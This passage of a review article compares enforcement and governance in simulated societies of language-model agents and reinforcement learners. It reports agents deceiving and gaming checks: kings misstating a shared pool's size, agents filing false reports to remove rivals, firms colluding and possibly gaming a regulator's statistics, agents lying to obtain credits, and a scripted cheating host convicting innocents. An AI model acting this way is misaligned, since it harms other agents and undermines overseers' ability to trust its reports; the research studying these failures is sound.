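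In the headline result, cooperation among Grok 3 agents, defined as contributing anything at all, was 16 per cent without a manager and 100 per cent with one. But agents in the managed groups could also talk to one another, and those in the comparison groups could not. In a separate test without a manager, talking alone raised Grok's cooperation to about 95 per cent. Qwen Plus agents never cooperated when they could not talk, reached 62 per cent when they could, and ended between 56 and 76 per cent when they also had a manager. The manager therefore seems to have added little in these groups.

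Mixed groups offer a fairer comparison, because their members could talk whether or not they had a manager. Each group combined five of six models. With an elected manager, 99 to 100 per cent of contributions were above zero in every mixture. Without one, cooperation was 9 to 19.5 percentage points lower in the five mixtures that included Qwen, and about the same in the sixth. Central punishment was thus most useful where talking had not persuaded everyone to cooperate. Seyedin and colleagues report averages over a few trials with no measure of spread, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

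### Voting leaders out

Elections rarely removed a manager. Groups running on a single model kept their first elected manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups replaced theirs in 4 of 48. Challengers split the opposing vote, so the sitting manager could win without a majority. Seyedin and colleagues see this as entrenched leadership. However, nearly everyone in the mixed groups was contributing, so voters may have had little reason to change managers.

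Paying the manager led agents running more of the models to offer private deals, such as rewards in return for votes, when competing for the job. Without a salary, only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen agents did so. With a salary of five tokens a round, agents running five of the six models did. Both sides kept only 18 per cent of the deals that the researchers could trace. Agents could not leave the group, so those who disliked a manager had to win a vote or accept that manager.

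Faulkner and colleagues found more benefit from elections in a version of the GovSim commons game with eight agents. In the elected groups, four agents are candidates, prompted to have personalities ranging from altruistic to competitive. At the start of each cycle, the candidates write plans for managing the resource and the other four agents vote. The winner leads the discussion and reports on the harvest, possibly falsely, but cannot stop anyone from taking too much. They leave enforcing group rules to future work.

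Across three models, groups with elected leaders harvested 55.4 per cent more in total than groups without leaders, and survived more than twice as long. They harvested 16.7 per cent more than groups with a fixed leader, but the average for fixed leaders includes competitive leaders, who ruined the resource almost at once. Among GPT-4o agents told to be truthful, the total harvest was 101 under a fixed competitive leader, 179 on average under elected leaders, and 221 under a fixed leader who cared about the group. Elections mainly protected groups from bad leaders, since voters favoured generous candidates and often gave competitive ones no votes at all.

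The candidates' personalities complicate the comparison with leaderless groups. Candidates harvest whether they win or lose, and they make up half of each group that elects a leader. Altruistic candidates took less than a sustainable share, so they could help preserve the resource without leading anyone. Comparing these groups with a leaderless group that has the same mix of personalities would show how much of the gain came from leadership.

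### Submission without a way back

Dai and colleagues ran nine agents on GPT-3.5, each starting with some land and two units of food. An agent eats one unit a day and can farm, trade, give things away or rob another agent. The victim of a robbery either fights back or concedes. If it concedes, it and any subordinates it has permanently become the robber's subordinates, and a subordinate cannot refuse its superior's demands.

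All four runs with the standard settings ended with everyone under one sovereign, in one case by day 21. Across 85 runs with various settings, robbery fell from 39 per cent of actions before that point to under 4 per cent afterwards, while farming rose from 48 to 74 per cent. Dai and colleagues compare this with Hobbes's theory. The theory also inspired Long's game for Q-learners, but Long's players could dismiss their sovereign at the next vote.

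The rules make a single sovereign very likely. An agent that has conceded can't become independent again, so the number of independent agents can fall but never rise. Eight concessions between independent agents reduce nine of them to one, which will eventually happen if agents keep conceding. The sovereign doesn't have to be much stronger than the others. When two agents' strengths differ by 0.2, a typical gap, the stronger wins only 55 per cent of their fights, so early luck may decide who ends up in charge.

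Agents took longer to unite under one sovereign when they had shorter memories. They normally remembered their last 30 interactions. When they remembered only the previous day, they needed more than 90 days on average to unite, and some groups never did. Dai and colleagues suggest that agents concede after learning from repeated defeats that fighting back is useless.

The sovereign does very little governing. According to the prompt, a superior will punish anyone who cheats in a trade, but it has no action for doing so. It also has no action for protecting a subordinate, although protection is supposed to be the reason for submitting. Robbery may have fallen simply because a passage in the prompt seems to rule out robbing fellow subordinates, which leaves few targets once everyone has the same ruler. The prompt also contains terms from Hobbes, such as "commonwealth", "glory" and "violent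 death", so the model may have been following a familiar story.

### A ruler nobody can remove

In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, four agents share a pool of $120 for 12 rounds. Whatever they leave doubles after each round, up to the original amount. In the basic game, all four choose at the same time and may take up to $30 each. A "boss" has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. A "king" also chooses last and may take everything that remains. The other agents cannot punish, replace or leave the boss or king, and they cannot talk to one another.

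Across eleven models, the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds was 34.5 per cent lower with a boss than among equals, and 72.7 per cent lower with a king. GPT-4o agents preserved the pool in all five runs with a king, but GPT-5 agents did so in none, though they always did with a boss. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels made no clear difference in the two models tested, so the king's powers probably mattered more than the title.

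A king that empties the pool also hurts itself. Each agent earns a third of what it takes plus a quarter of what everyone leaves. Suppose the other three take $15 each, leaving $75. A king that takes all $75 earns $25 but ends the game, while one that takes $15 earns $20 and can repeat this in every later round, for a total of $240. GPT-4o-mini kings nevertheless took $72.60 on average in the first round. Unlike the centres in the delegation study, which could profit from exploitation, these kings gave up far more than they gained. The threat of losing members might not restrain such a ruler, since it already ignores a larger loss.

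In a final version, the king announced the pool's size before the others chose, and could lie about it. The pool lasted even less often, with survival 87.3 per cent lower than among equals. In the six models examined most closely, kings gave a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most understated the pool, which could lead the others to take less and leave more for the king.

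## Honest and dishonest enforcers in simulated language-model societies

The kings in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* lied about the size of the pool, but they could not punish. An enforcer that decides who is guilty can do more damage, because it can protect offenders and convict the innocent. In 2026, several teams tested language-model agents under different kinds of enforcement, and one team made its enforcer cheat.

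### A town with laws but no enforcement

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) put ten agents in a simulated town for 15 days. Each agent has a role, such as scientist or conflict mediator, and more than 120 possible actions. An agent dies if it runs out of energy, and it needs credits to recharge. The agents can amend the town's constitution if 70 per cent of them agree, and they can vote to remove a member. Violence, theft and arson are illegal but possible.

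Agents can file complaints at a police station, but nothing happens to the accused. According to *Guardrails Between Agents*, this was deliberate, since the project aimed partly to see how far agents follow shared rules without enforcement. Akkil and colleagues ran the same town with four different models and with a mixture of them.

| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Crime | Self-government |
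|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | None | 58 proposals, 32 new articles in the constitution |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | Rose throughout | 12 new articles |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | None, all dead within four days | Rose fast until the agents died | A few proposals, no new articles |
| GPT-5-mini | None | Very little | No votes |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 15 new articles |

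The number of survivors is a poor measure of violence. GPT-5-mini's agents died out with hardly any crime, while all of Gemini's survived despite a great deal of it. Based on the logs, the Grok agents appear to have died because they ran out of energy, not because they attacked one another. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times but give figures for one typical run. They used each company's cheaper models.

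Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports that the project's researchers say the models turned to crime because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities. The Grok agents, however, began punching each other within hours, and five of the ten had broken the law by the end of the first day.

The roles probably contributed, since the conflict mediator, an agent called Anchor, is instructed to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". But a role doesn't determine behaviour on its own. Claude agents with the same ten roles committed no crimes. In the mixed town, Anchor ran on Gemini and committed only 3 of the 237 violations, while two other Gemini agents committed 216.

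One of the mixed town's two Claude agents also broke the law, after an arsonist burned its home twice. It threatened the arsonist once and stole from it twice, its only violations in 4,122 actions. Akkil and colleagues see this as drift towards the surrounding population's norms, but it also looks like peer punishment. Since complaints had no effect, a victim could either retaliate illegally or try to persuade most of the town to act. The crime statistics count retaliation the same way as an unprovoked attack.

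### Refusing a crime or punishing it afterwards

The program behind Emergence World is not public, so three researchers at the company CoordX rebuilt the town to add enforcement. *Guardrails Between Agents* reports 79 main runs, each with ten agents, 39 possible actions and two or three simulated days. A single Grok model ran every agent, because the Grok town had been among the most violent. From the second study on, the researchers also raised the rewards for crime until a town without enforcement produced at least ten crimes a day. The experiments therefore compare forms of enforcement and give little evidence of how often agents would offend elsewhere.

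The three researchers have an interest in the outcome because two of them designed the protocol that keeps a signed record of every action, and all three designed the system of rules that can block an action. To limit the effect of this interest, they registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run.

The study compared two ways of dealing with four crimes: punching, threatening, stealing and arson. Under prevention, the software blocks the action. Under deterrence, the action takes effect, but a victim or witness can report it, and the software penalises the offender at once if it finds the report proven. In one version of deterrence, a true report succeeds at about the rate at which police in New South Wales take legal action over a similar crime, from 6.5 per cent for arson to 48.6 per cent for intimidation. In the other, the software checks the signed record, so every true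 report succeeds.

The second study had five runs of three days for each arrangement.

| Enforcement | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | All crimes | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 152 | 39 | 191 | 0 of 3 |
| Sanctions, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 267 | 17 of 43 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 251 | 9 | 260 | 11 of 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |

Both versions with sanctions had more crime than the town without enforcement. Anchor caused the whole increase, while the other nine agents committed less than half as many crimes as they did without enforcement. Across these and six further runs, Anchor committed 827 of the study's 917 crimes, or 90 per cent.

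It is doubtful that sanctions caused the increase. The five runs with certain proof had 123, 89, 13, 33 and 2 crimes, so one unusual run can change the total a lot. Agents also filed only 28 proven reports in ten runs, probably because they had to walk to the police station to file one. Offenders committed 61 crimes in revenge against agents that had reported them, but this is less than half of the increase.

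In a third study, agents could report crimes from anywhere, and they reported about a third of them. When proof was certain, 36 of 39 reports succeeded, and the five two-day runs had 118 crimes in total. When proof was uncertain, 21 of 50 reports succeeded, and there were 154 crimes. The other nine agents again accounted for much of the difference, committing 11 crimes when proof was certain and 28 when it was uncertain. The prompts stated how likely a report was to succeed, so that information may have mattered as much as the proof itself.

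Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions in this study. After a sanction, the offender typically committed its next crime one simulated hour later, on its next turn.

### Why the main offender carried on

In the economic theory of crime, a sanction deters a self-interested offender if

chance of a sanction × size of the sanction ≥ gain from the crime.

A successful threat earned an agent 80 points of Influence, a score that determined its pay for work. A proven report took away 210. With a third of crimes reported and every report proven, an offender lost about 69 points per threat on average, less than it gained. Agents would have had to report at least 38 per cent of threats to make them unprofitable. On these figures, an offender that cared only about its score would have kept making threats too.

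But Anchor probably wasn't making this calculation. When the researchers made Influence worthless in six runs of the second study, crime fell in three of the paired comparisons and rose in the other three. In its explanations, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict that its profile instructed it to seek. A larger penalty might therefore have changed little, though the researchers didn't test one. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a finding from *Law in Silico* that agents committed fewer crimes when they expected harsher punishment, but that experiment tested single decisions rather than an offender with a standing instruction to cause trouble.

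Deterrence also left reporting, the least attractive part of enforcement, to the agents. The program supplied the verdict and the penalty, but an agent that filed a report risked revenge. Everyone in town stood to benefit from the report, so an agent that kept quiet was a second-order free-rider.

Software that refuses crimes does not depend on agents to report them. In the second study, the software refused 37 attempted crimes, 36 of them by Anchor. The design guaranteed that none took effect, because the software rejected the only action that could carry out each crime. Blocked agents may still look for a substitute. In one run of the first study, where the software allowed a limited number of each crime, agents moved on to punching once they had used up the allowance for threats.

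Refusal also works only if software can recognise the offence from the form of the action. In the Emergence World town where Claude ran all ten agents, nobody punched, stole or burned anything. But Akkil and colleagues found 18 cases in which agents asked others for credits and falsely claimed to have none, the most verified lies in any of the five towns. A rule that blocks theft would let all of these messages through, because a false request for help looks the same as a true one.

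### A regulator that changed behaviour

Sanctions worked much better on agents whose goal was the thing the sanction took away. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had two language-model firms sell two goods over many rounds. The firms could not communicate. Each round, they chose how much of each good to produce, and prices fell as total output rose. Firms in this position can collude by dividing the market, with each producing one good and facing little competition.

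Figures from an earlier study that the researchers replicated show why collusion is tempting. The price of each good is 100 minus half the quantity on sale, and each firm can make one good for 40 a unit and the other for 50. If the firms compete, both goods sell for 63.33 and each firm earns 1,444 a round. If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, the price can rise to 70 and each earns 1,800 a round, a gain of 356.

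The regulator is a program that follows published rules. It looks for signs of collusion in the public record of output, such as one firm dominating the sale of a good. A firm first gets a warning, then fines of 35, 75 and 100 per cent of its profit for the round, and finally a temporary ban from the market. It can regain good standing. In the example, a 35 per cent fine is 630, so collusion becomes unprofitable if the regulator fines the firm in more than 56 per cent of rounds. With a 75 per cent fine, the threshold falls to 26 per cent of rounds.

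Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared this regulator with no regulation and with a written ban on collusion in each firm's prompt, in 90 runs each. Severe collusion occurred in 50 per cent of runs without regulation, 44 per cent with the ban and 5.6 per cent with the regulator. The ban had no reliable effect, and firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more with it than without it.

The regulator had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, and it issued 303 warnings and 427 fines in total. Its notices also told the firms each round where they stood and how to recover, so the firms may have responded partly to this guidance. The study also measured collusion with much the same statistics that the regulator monitored, so a firm could satisfy both the regulator and the study's measure by producing some of each good without competing hard on price. Profits did fall by about 16 per cent, but the fines themselves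 probably caused part of that fall.

### Contracts, mediators and reputation

Some central arrangements can make cooperation worthwhile without punishing anyone afterwards. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of encouraging selfish agents to cooperate, using six models and four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game. With repetition, agents meet the same partner again and can retaliate. With reputation, they change partners but see the new partner's recent behaviour. A mediator chooses moves for every agent that delegates to it, following a plan that all agents can read. A contract transfers payments between agents based on their actions.

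The results below use a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). The last column shows what happens if the population gradually shifts towards the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | Equal mix of models | After the shift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 2 |
| Reputation, including the record of past partners | 23 | Not tested |
| Reputation, the partner's record only | 32 | Not tested |
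| Repetition | 59 | 99 |
| Mediator | 70 | 100 |
| Contract | 80 | 100 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation. The difference in results seems to come from how much each agent has to work out for itself. Once the agents have accepted a good contract, cooperating is usually the best move whatever the others do. With reputation, each agent has to judge a stranger's record and trust that others will judge its own record fairly. The models did this badly, and even cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with those that had no record.

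The agents themselves wrote and voted on the contracts and the mediators' plans used in the two central arrangements. The software then carried out the winning text, as it does with the voted laws in GovSim-SelfGovern. The central arrangements' advantage over repetition disappeared once the population had shifted, which suggests that a centre helps most when some agents play badly. *Guardrails Between Agents* cites a similar result from a simulated marketplace with 18 agents, where a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade did better than sanctions or a court.

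Tewolde and colleagues assume a mediator that always follows its published plan and contracts that always pay out. The regulator in the market experiment was also designed to be honest. These results show what agents gain from a reliable enforcer, but not what they lose if it acts against them.

### A host that cheats

The fourth study in *Guardrails Between Agents* put a dishonest enforcer in charge. The researchers divided the ten agents among three organisations. One, which I will call the host, had four agents, including Anchor, and the other two had three each. In half the runs, the host ran the whole platform, refusing crimes, keeping the only log and judging every report.

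In the other half, each organisation checked a shared record for itself. An action took effect only if every organisation except the acting agent's accepted it. A report succeeded only if organisations other than the accused's found the signed entry for the crime.

In half the runs of each kind, the first organisation cheated according to a script. It let its own agents commit crimes, tried to delete the evidence, and every four hours accused a random agent from another organisation of a crime that had not happened. Each combination had five runs.

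| Platform | Crimes | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|
| Central host, honest | 0 | – |
| Central host, cheating | 71 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared record, all honest | 0 | – |
| Shared record, one organisation cheating | 0 | 0 of 55 |

An honest host kept crime as low as the shared record did, so the extra checking made a difference to crime only when the host cheated. The cheating host also rejected all 42 of the agents' complaints. Anchor committed all 71 crimes, 39 against members of its own organisation, who filed 15 of the complaints.

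Without any enforcement, the second study had 191 crimes over three days, or about 127 per two days. The town with the cheating host had fewer, although runs vary too much to conclude much from this. But agents in the other two organisations suffered 32 crimes and 55 wrongful sanctions, so the host harmed them more often by punishing them than by letting its own agents attack them. The script fixed the number of false reports, and a more cautious cheat might file fewer. Still, a host that could refuse actions but not convict anyone could not have imposed those 55 sanctions, which is a reason to give the two jobs to different bodies.

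The agents did little to protect themselves. The researchers expected the victims to stop complaining when complaints achieved nothing, but agents in the other two organisations filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second. They retaliated no more than they did under an honest host, and nobody proposed removing an agent of the cheating organisation. The prompt may explain some of this patience, because it assured agents that the record would prove any reported crime. They also had few useful options. If the rebuilt town kept the 70 per cent rule, removal needed seven votes, and the two victimised organisations had only six members between them. Removing Anchor would not have changed who ran the platform either. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations, delegates could leave a centre that exploited them after an epoch, but these agents had no other platform to go to.

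The shared record succeeded largely because its rules gave the cheating organisation no say over its own agents' actions. The agents also could not attack the protocol, and only one of the three organisations cheated. Since all other organisations must accept an action, a dishonest one could block lawful actions, but the script did not include this kind of cheating. The study used one model, one dominant offender and five runs of each kind, so it demonstrates how a captured host can do harm but can't show how often hosts would cheat or how other agents would respond.

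### Accusers that cheat

Even an honest enforcer can punish the wrong agent if agents can make false accusations. Ye and Steinhardt tested this in three competitive settings: marketing on social media, chatbots competing for users, and fishing in a shared lake. Half of the agents in each group were misaligned. In one version, these agents were further trained on unrelated bad material, such as insecure code or poor medical advice. In others, they were prompted to win at all costs, with or without hints about misusing reports.

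Under the simplest mechanism, any report immediately removes its target. In marketing and among the chatbots, the agents with the unrelated bad training used false reports to get rid of competitors, and compliant agents disappeared almost as fast as violators. In the fishing game, the same agents mostly reported real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest this is because overfishing hurts the accuser too, whereas in the other settings the accuser gains from removing any competitor, guilty or not.

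This reverses the second-order free-rider problem. When punishment removes a rival, the accuser benefits directly and needs no other incentive to report, but it gains as much from a false report as from a true one.

A second mechanism has a small language model check each report before removing anyone. This helped in almost every setting, but false accusers could try again. A third mechanism removes any agent whose report fails the check, which stops persistent abusers but also removes agents who make an honest mistake.

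The most robust design instead keeps a reliability score for each reporter. An agent with *v* confirmed and *f* rejected reports has a score of

(2 + *v*) / (3 + *v* + penalty).

Reports from unreliable agents count for less, and the checker looks at an accused agent only when its accusers' scores add up to at least two-thirds. In the simple version, the penalty for false reports equals their number, *f*. In the escalating version, each false report adds more than the one before, so with a factor of 3 the penalty is 3 × (1 + 2 + … + *f*).

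| False reports | Simple score | Confirmed reports needed to recover | Escalating score | Confirmed reports needed to recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | – | 0.67 | – |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

With the simple score, an agent can keep its influence by mixing false reports with true ones. The escalating score makes this increasingly hard, while an honest agent that errs once can recover and never risks removal for that error.

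Ye and Steinhardt scored each mechanism by how much faster it removed violators than compliant agents, where a score of 1 is no better than chance. Across 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent, removing agents on any report scored below 1 in five. Removing false accusers scored higher than any other mechanism in five combinations, reaching 6.83 in one, but scored only 0.72 in another. The escalating-score mechanism ranked first or second in 11 of the 12 and never scored below 1.77, so it is the safer choice for a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will join.

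These safeguards make peer enforcement less decentralised. Agents still decide whom to report, but the platform keeps the scores and runs the checker that determines guilt. Ye and Steinhardt assume an honest platform and did not test attacks on the checker. A dishonest operator could uphold false reports, just as the cheating host did.

A shared record would help with only some of these accusations. It can prove that an agent never posted a particular advertisement, but if the agent did post it, someone still has to decide whether it was misleading. Competing organisations may well disagree about that even when they hold the same record.

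## What existing comparisons of the two kinds of simulation show

Nearly all the experiments described so far used only one kind of agent. If reinforcement learners seldom punish and language-model agents punish readily, the difference may come from the agents or from the games they played. To find out which, researchers have to put both kinds in the same environment. Dizaji (2024) came close to this in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills* by building similar economies with each kind.

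### One economy, built twice

Dizaji studied how different forms of government affect the work agents choose. The first version extends the AI Economist, in which a planner learns to tax reinforcement learners. Six agents gather wood, stone and iron, and any two of these materials make a house. Three agents are experts who can build from the start. The other three are novices, who can buy houses from the experts or buy enough building skill to make their own. Both kinds of trade bring income to buyer and seller, and only building takes labour.

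The planner sets the tax rates and the revenue goes into making materials more plentiful. Three systems of government differ in who decides which materials benefit:

- Under the Full-Libertarian system, each agent ranks the materials and invests its own taxes accordingly.
- Under the Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian system, the agents vote by ranking the materials, and the planner invests all the revenue according to the result.
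- Under the Full-Utilitarian system, the planner decides alone.

The second version uses Concordia, a software library for simulations with language-model agents, which Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space*. A Concordia agent has a memory of past events. To choose an action, it typically asks itself what kind of situation it is in, what kind of person it is, and what such a person would do in that situation. It then describes its action in ordinary language. Another agent, called the game master after the storyteller in games like Dungeons and Dragons, decides what happens as a result and keeps track of quantities such as money. In Dizaji's economy, the game master also sets the taxes for six characters with the same roles as the reinforcement learners.

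| | Reinforcement learners | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets taxes | A planner that learns by trial and error | The game master, which also runs the world |
| Goal of taxation | Equality multiplied by productivity, or welfare weighted towards the poor | Equality alone, or productivity alone |
| Length | 5,000 training episodes | Ten episodes, without training |
| Main measure | Houses built relative to houses traded and to skill traded | Amounts of building, house trading and skill trading |
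| System that came out ahead | Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian | Full-Utilitarian if the goal was equality, Full-Libertarian if it was productivity |

### Why the results say little about government

The two versions measured different things, so their results don't establish that learners respond best to voting while language-model agents respond best to one of the extremes. Suppose agents build 10 houses and trade 5 under one government, and build 20 and trade 20 under another. The first government has the higher ratio of building to trading, but the second has more of both. So the two kinds of agent could behave identically and still appear to favour different governments.

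Even among the reinforcement learners, which system did best depended on the measure. Their ratios were highest under the system with voting, but productivity, equality and the welfare of the worst-off agent were all highest under the Full-Utilitarian system, where agents had no vote.

The goals of taxation also differed. Dizaji averaged the learners' results over two planners with different goals, and no game master had either goal. In the AI Economist, program code determines what happens when an agent builds a house, whereas in Concordia the game master does much of this using a language model. The model's mistakes can therefore change the simulated world as well as the agents' decisions. Dizaji reports one incident in which the model made something up.

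Dizaji also ran each combination of government and goal only once. If chance alone determined which of the three systems came out ahead, two simulations would disagree two times out of three. Dizaji acknowledges that single runs are a limitation, and that 5,000 episodes may be too few for the learners to settle. If each episode had 1,000 steps, as in the original AI Economist, the learners trained for five million steps, compared with the billion that Zheng and colleagues used in their main phase.

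Dizaji presents the work as exploratory, and it is most useful for showing that one person can build roughly the same economy in both frameworks. It doesn't address enforcement, because the agents cannot punish one another. Dizaji ends the paper by proposing to compare how central and decentralised enforcement emerge in the two kinds of simulation. A search of preprints up to early December 2026 found no such comparison.

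### A shared test with a hidden norm

The closest later comparison is *NormGym*, which tests newcomers to a community that enforces a hidden norm. It puts language-model agents, reinforcement learners and people in the same grid world and scores them the same way. The newcomer has to reach two goals in order, such as a café counter and then an exit. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as a ban on leaving by the left door or on moving during odd-numbered turns. Anyone who breaks the norm receives a red cross that everyone can see. The newcomer also loses 20 points for each violation, as much as it earns by reaching both goals.

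The language models had 200 steps to learn each norm, while the designers trained a new reinforcement learner for each norm over a million steps. The table shows how often newcomers then reached both goals without a violation.

| Newcomer | Familiar layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Four smaller open models | 0–3.3% | 0–4.0% |
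| Reinforcement learner, better of two networks | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| People, best result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The figures for people cover half of the norms and show what is possible, not how well a typical person does.

The reinforcement learners could find their way around. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they reached at least 98 per cent of their goals in the familiar layout. With the penalties, they reached at most 16 per cent and spent more than half of their steps waiting. In about a fifth of the test episodes, they waited at every step.

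The reward formula helps explain this. Each step subtracts 0.1 points, so an agent that waits for 100 steps loses 10. An agent that reaches both goals in 30 steps but breaks the norm once ends with 20 − 3 − 20 = −3, which is better than waiting. With two violations it ends with −23, which is worse. A learner that keeps breaking a norm while exploring may therefore learn to stand still before it learns the norm.

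The two kinds of agents had the same world and scoring but received different help. The language models received a prompt with an explanation of the setting, the penalties and the task, their last ten steps, and a record of earlier violations. They were also asked at every step what they thought the norm was. The reinforcement learners received the current state as numbers and their previous move. They had no record of whether they had already visited a marked zone, which one norm required them to do before sitting down.

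The choice of learning algorithm can also change the result. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) trained five agents on a commons game with two common algorithms. Agents using a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action, harvested too much at first, then gradually changed their behaviour. Agents using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, kept overharvesting even after prolonged training. Dizaji's learners used PPO and those in *NormGym* used DQN, so neither study's results can be generalised to all reinforcement learners. Results also varied widely among the language models, so findings from one model should not be generalised to the others.

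### Learning from one's own punishment

The most important finding for enforcement in *NormGym* is that the language models' beliefs about the norm improved most after they broke it themselves, less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents had to keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It saw others come closer 173 times without being punished, but kept the belief until it was punished for a move of its own. Most people who took the test said they had relied on watching others, either alone or together with their own experience.

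An ordinary reinforcement learner has a similar difficulty learning from the punishment of others, because only its own penalties enter its reward. Vinitsky and colleagues made such learning possible by giving their learners a separate classifier. If witnesses learn little, a public punishment mainly teaches the offender, and a group has to punish more often before all its members know the rule.

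More training did not remove this weakness. *NormGym* used reinforcement learning to fine-tune a small language model on some norms and then tested it on others. The model's success rate rose from 0 to 13.7 per cent, but it still barely revised its beliefs after watching other agents.

### Differences that any comparison must face

Even in identical worlds, the two kinds of agent would start from different places and learn in different ways.

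| | Reinforcement learner | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Motive to punish | The reward its designers chose | Its training text and its prompt |
| Customs at the start | None | Those it has read about, including police and courts |
| What experience changes | The weights of its network | Mostly its memory |
| Typical amount of experience | Millions of steps | Tens of rounds |
| What a new run repeats | The training, from new random weights | The game, with the same trained model |

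Reinforcement learners and language-model agents differ greatly in their motives for punishing. Dasgupta and Musolesi's reinforcement learners never learned to punish defectors when doing so left them worse off. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), an agent running on GPT-4o watched someone keep all of $10 instead of sharing it, and could pay $2 to take $6 from that person. The simplest version of the agent punished every time.

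People vary more than that, so Cross and colleagues added components to the prompt until the agents' behaviour resembled human results. Giving agents different personalities made some stop punishing. When a further component had them consider what others were thinking, they also trusted punishers more, sending them 22 per cent more money in a later game. With both components, 64.8 per cent of agents punished when their next partner would learn of it, and 48.9 per cent when nobody would. Punishing in private gains the punisher nothing in this game, so a learner rewarded only in dollars should eventually stop doing it.

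Designers could thus adjust the motive to punish through the prompt, much as they adjust it in reinforcement learners through the reward. The prompt could also change how useful a sanction appeared. In a second experiment, agents played a public goods game in which they could gossip to warn others about a player and, in one version, also vote to exclude someone for a round. People contributed most when exclusion was possible. For agents with personalities and the component about other minds, contributions did not differ significantly between gossip alone and gossip with exclusion. Agents contributed more with exclusion when prompted to think about long-term earnings, but more without it when prompted to reflect on emotions instead.

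The version that took earnings into account reproduced five of the six human patterns Cross and colleagues looked for. But they had chosen its components partly by checking which fitted, so the match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Similar outcomes can also have different causes. For example, the models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study that matched people's contributions did so but chose rewards more often than punishments.

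### Motives from training and motives from the prompt

Researchers can partly separate the two sources of a language model's motives by changing the stakes in a game. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) gave six agents 40 units each and let them contribute to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, all the agents would lose their remaining units with some probability. When this probability is zero, contributing only loses units. An agent that gives an equal share of the target keeps 20 instead of 40.

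Four of the five models contributed even at zero risk. Replacing phrases such as "climate account" with neutral ones made little difference, so the moral tone of the prompt was probably not the cause. However, telling agents that only their own final payoff mattered reduced zero-risk contributions in most models. Several models could correctly identify which strategy earned more at a given risk, yet their contributions hardly changed with the risk. The tendency to contribute seems to come from training, though the prompt could weaken it.

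Training can give a model both habits and knowledge of institutions. Even when the norms are arbitrary, as in *NormGym*, the model still has general knowledge that communities have rules and punish offenders.

Giving both kinds of agent the same number of rounds would not make their experience equal. A reinforcement learner has barely begun to learn after 200 steps, while the stronger language models in *NormGym* did most of their learning in the first 50 steps and then improved little, although they kept breaking the norm. Teo found that some language models adjust even less.

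The two kinds of simulation also differ in how independent their repeated runs are. Ten runs with reinforcement learners usually involve ten separately trained populations, whereas ten runs with one language model all start from the same training. If the language model runs all end with the same institution, a bias from that training may be the reason.

### Who supplies the stakes

Anagnou and Salge raise a more general objection to experiments with language-model agents. Punishment works only if an agent acts as if it has something to lose, which they call a stake. In most experiments, the researcher provides the stake by specifying a payoff, and often a goal such as earning as many units as possible. The prompt may also describe a game covered in the model's training text, or even name it as a public goods game. The outcome then follows largely from the payoffs. Such experiments can show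 that language models can sustain a norm, but not which norms they would form if the researcher didn't specify what to value.

One reply is that designers tilt the incentives of reinforcement learners just as much, for instance by rewarding them for punishing offenders. Even a learner that serves only as a baseline may have a carefully shaped reward. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) compares policies written by language models with a Q-learner that receives half its own reward plus half the group's average, minus a penalty connected with the beam that agents can fire. In the seven-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, this half-and-half formula alone would cut a contributor's loss from 15.43 to 6.86 points, so if a learner cooperates under such a formula, much of that cooperation is due to the designer's choice of reward.

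Anagnou and Salge accept much of this. They note that laboratory experiments with people also specify payoffs, and they describe the reward in multi-agent reinforcement learning as loaded too. They worry that researchers know a good deal about what people value outside the laboratory but very little about what language models value. A reinforcement learner pursues only its reward, so anyone who reads the reward formula knows its goal. A language model has the stakes stated in its prompt and others left over from training, which nobody has listed. The contributions at zero risk probably result from these leftover stakes.

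Designers who give agents a stake also leave some of the outcome undetermined. Anagnou and Salge describe an experiment by Calvano and colleagues in which reinforcement learners set prices in a simulated market. The designers rewarded the learners for profit but did not program them to punish each other. The learners came to keep prices above the competitive level and to start temporary price wars to punish any firm that undercut the others. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices.

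## How to run the same enforcement experiment with both kinds of agent

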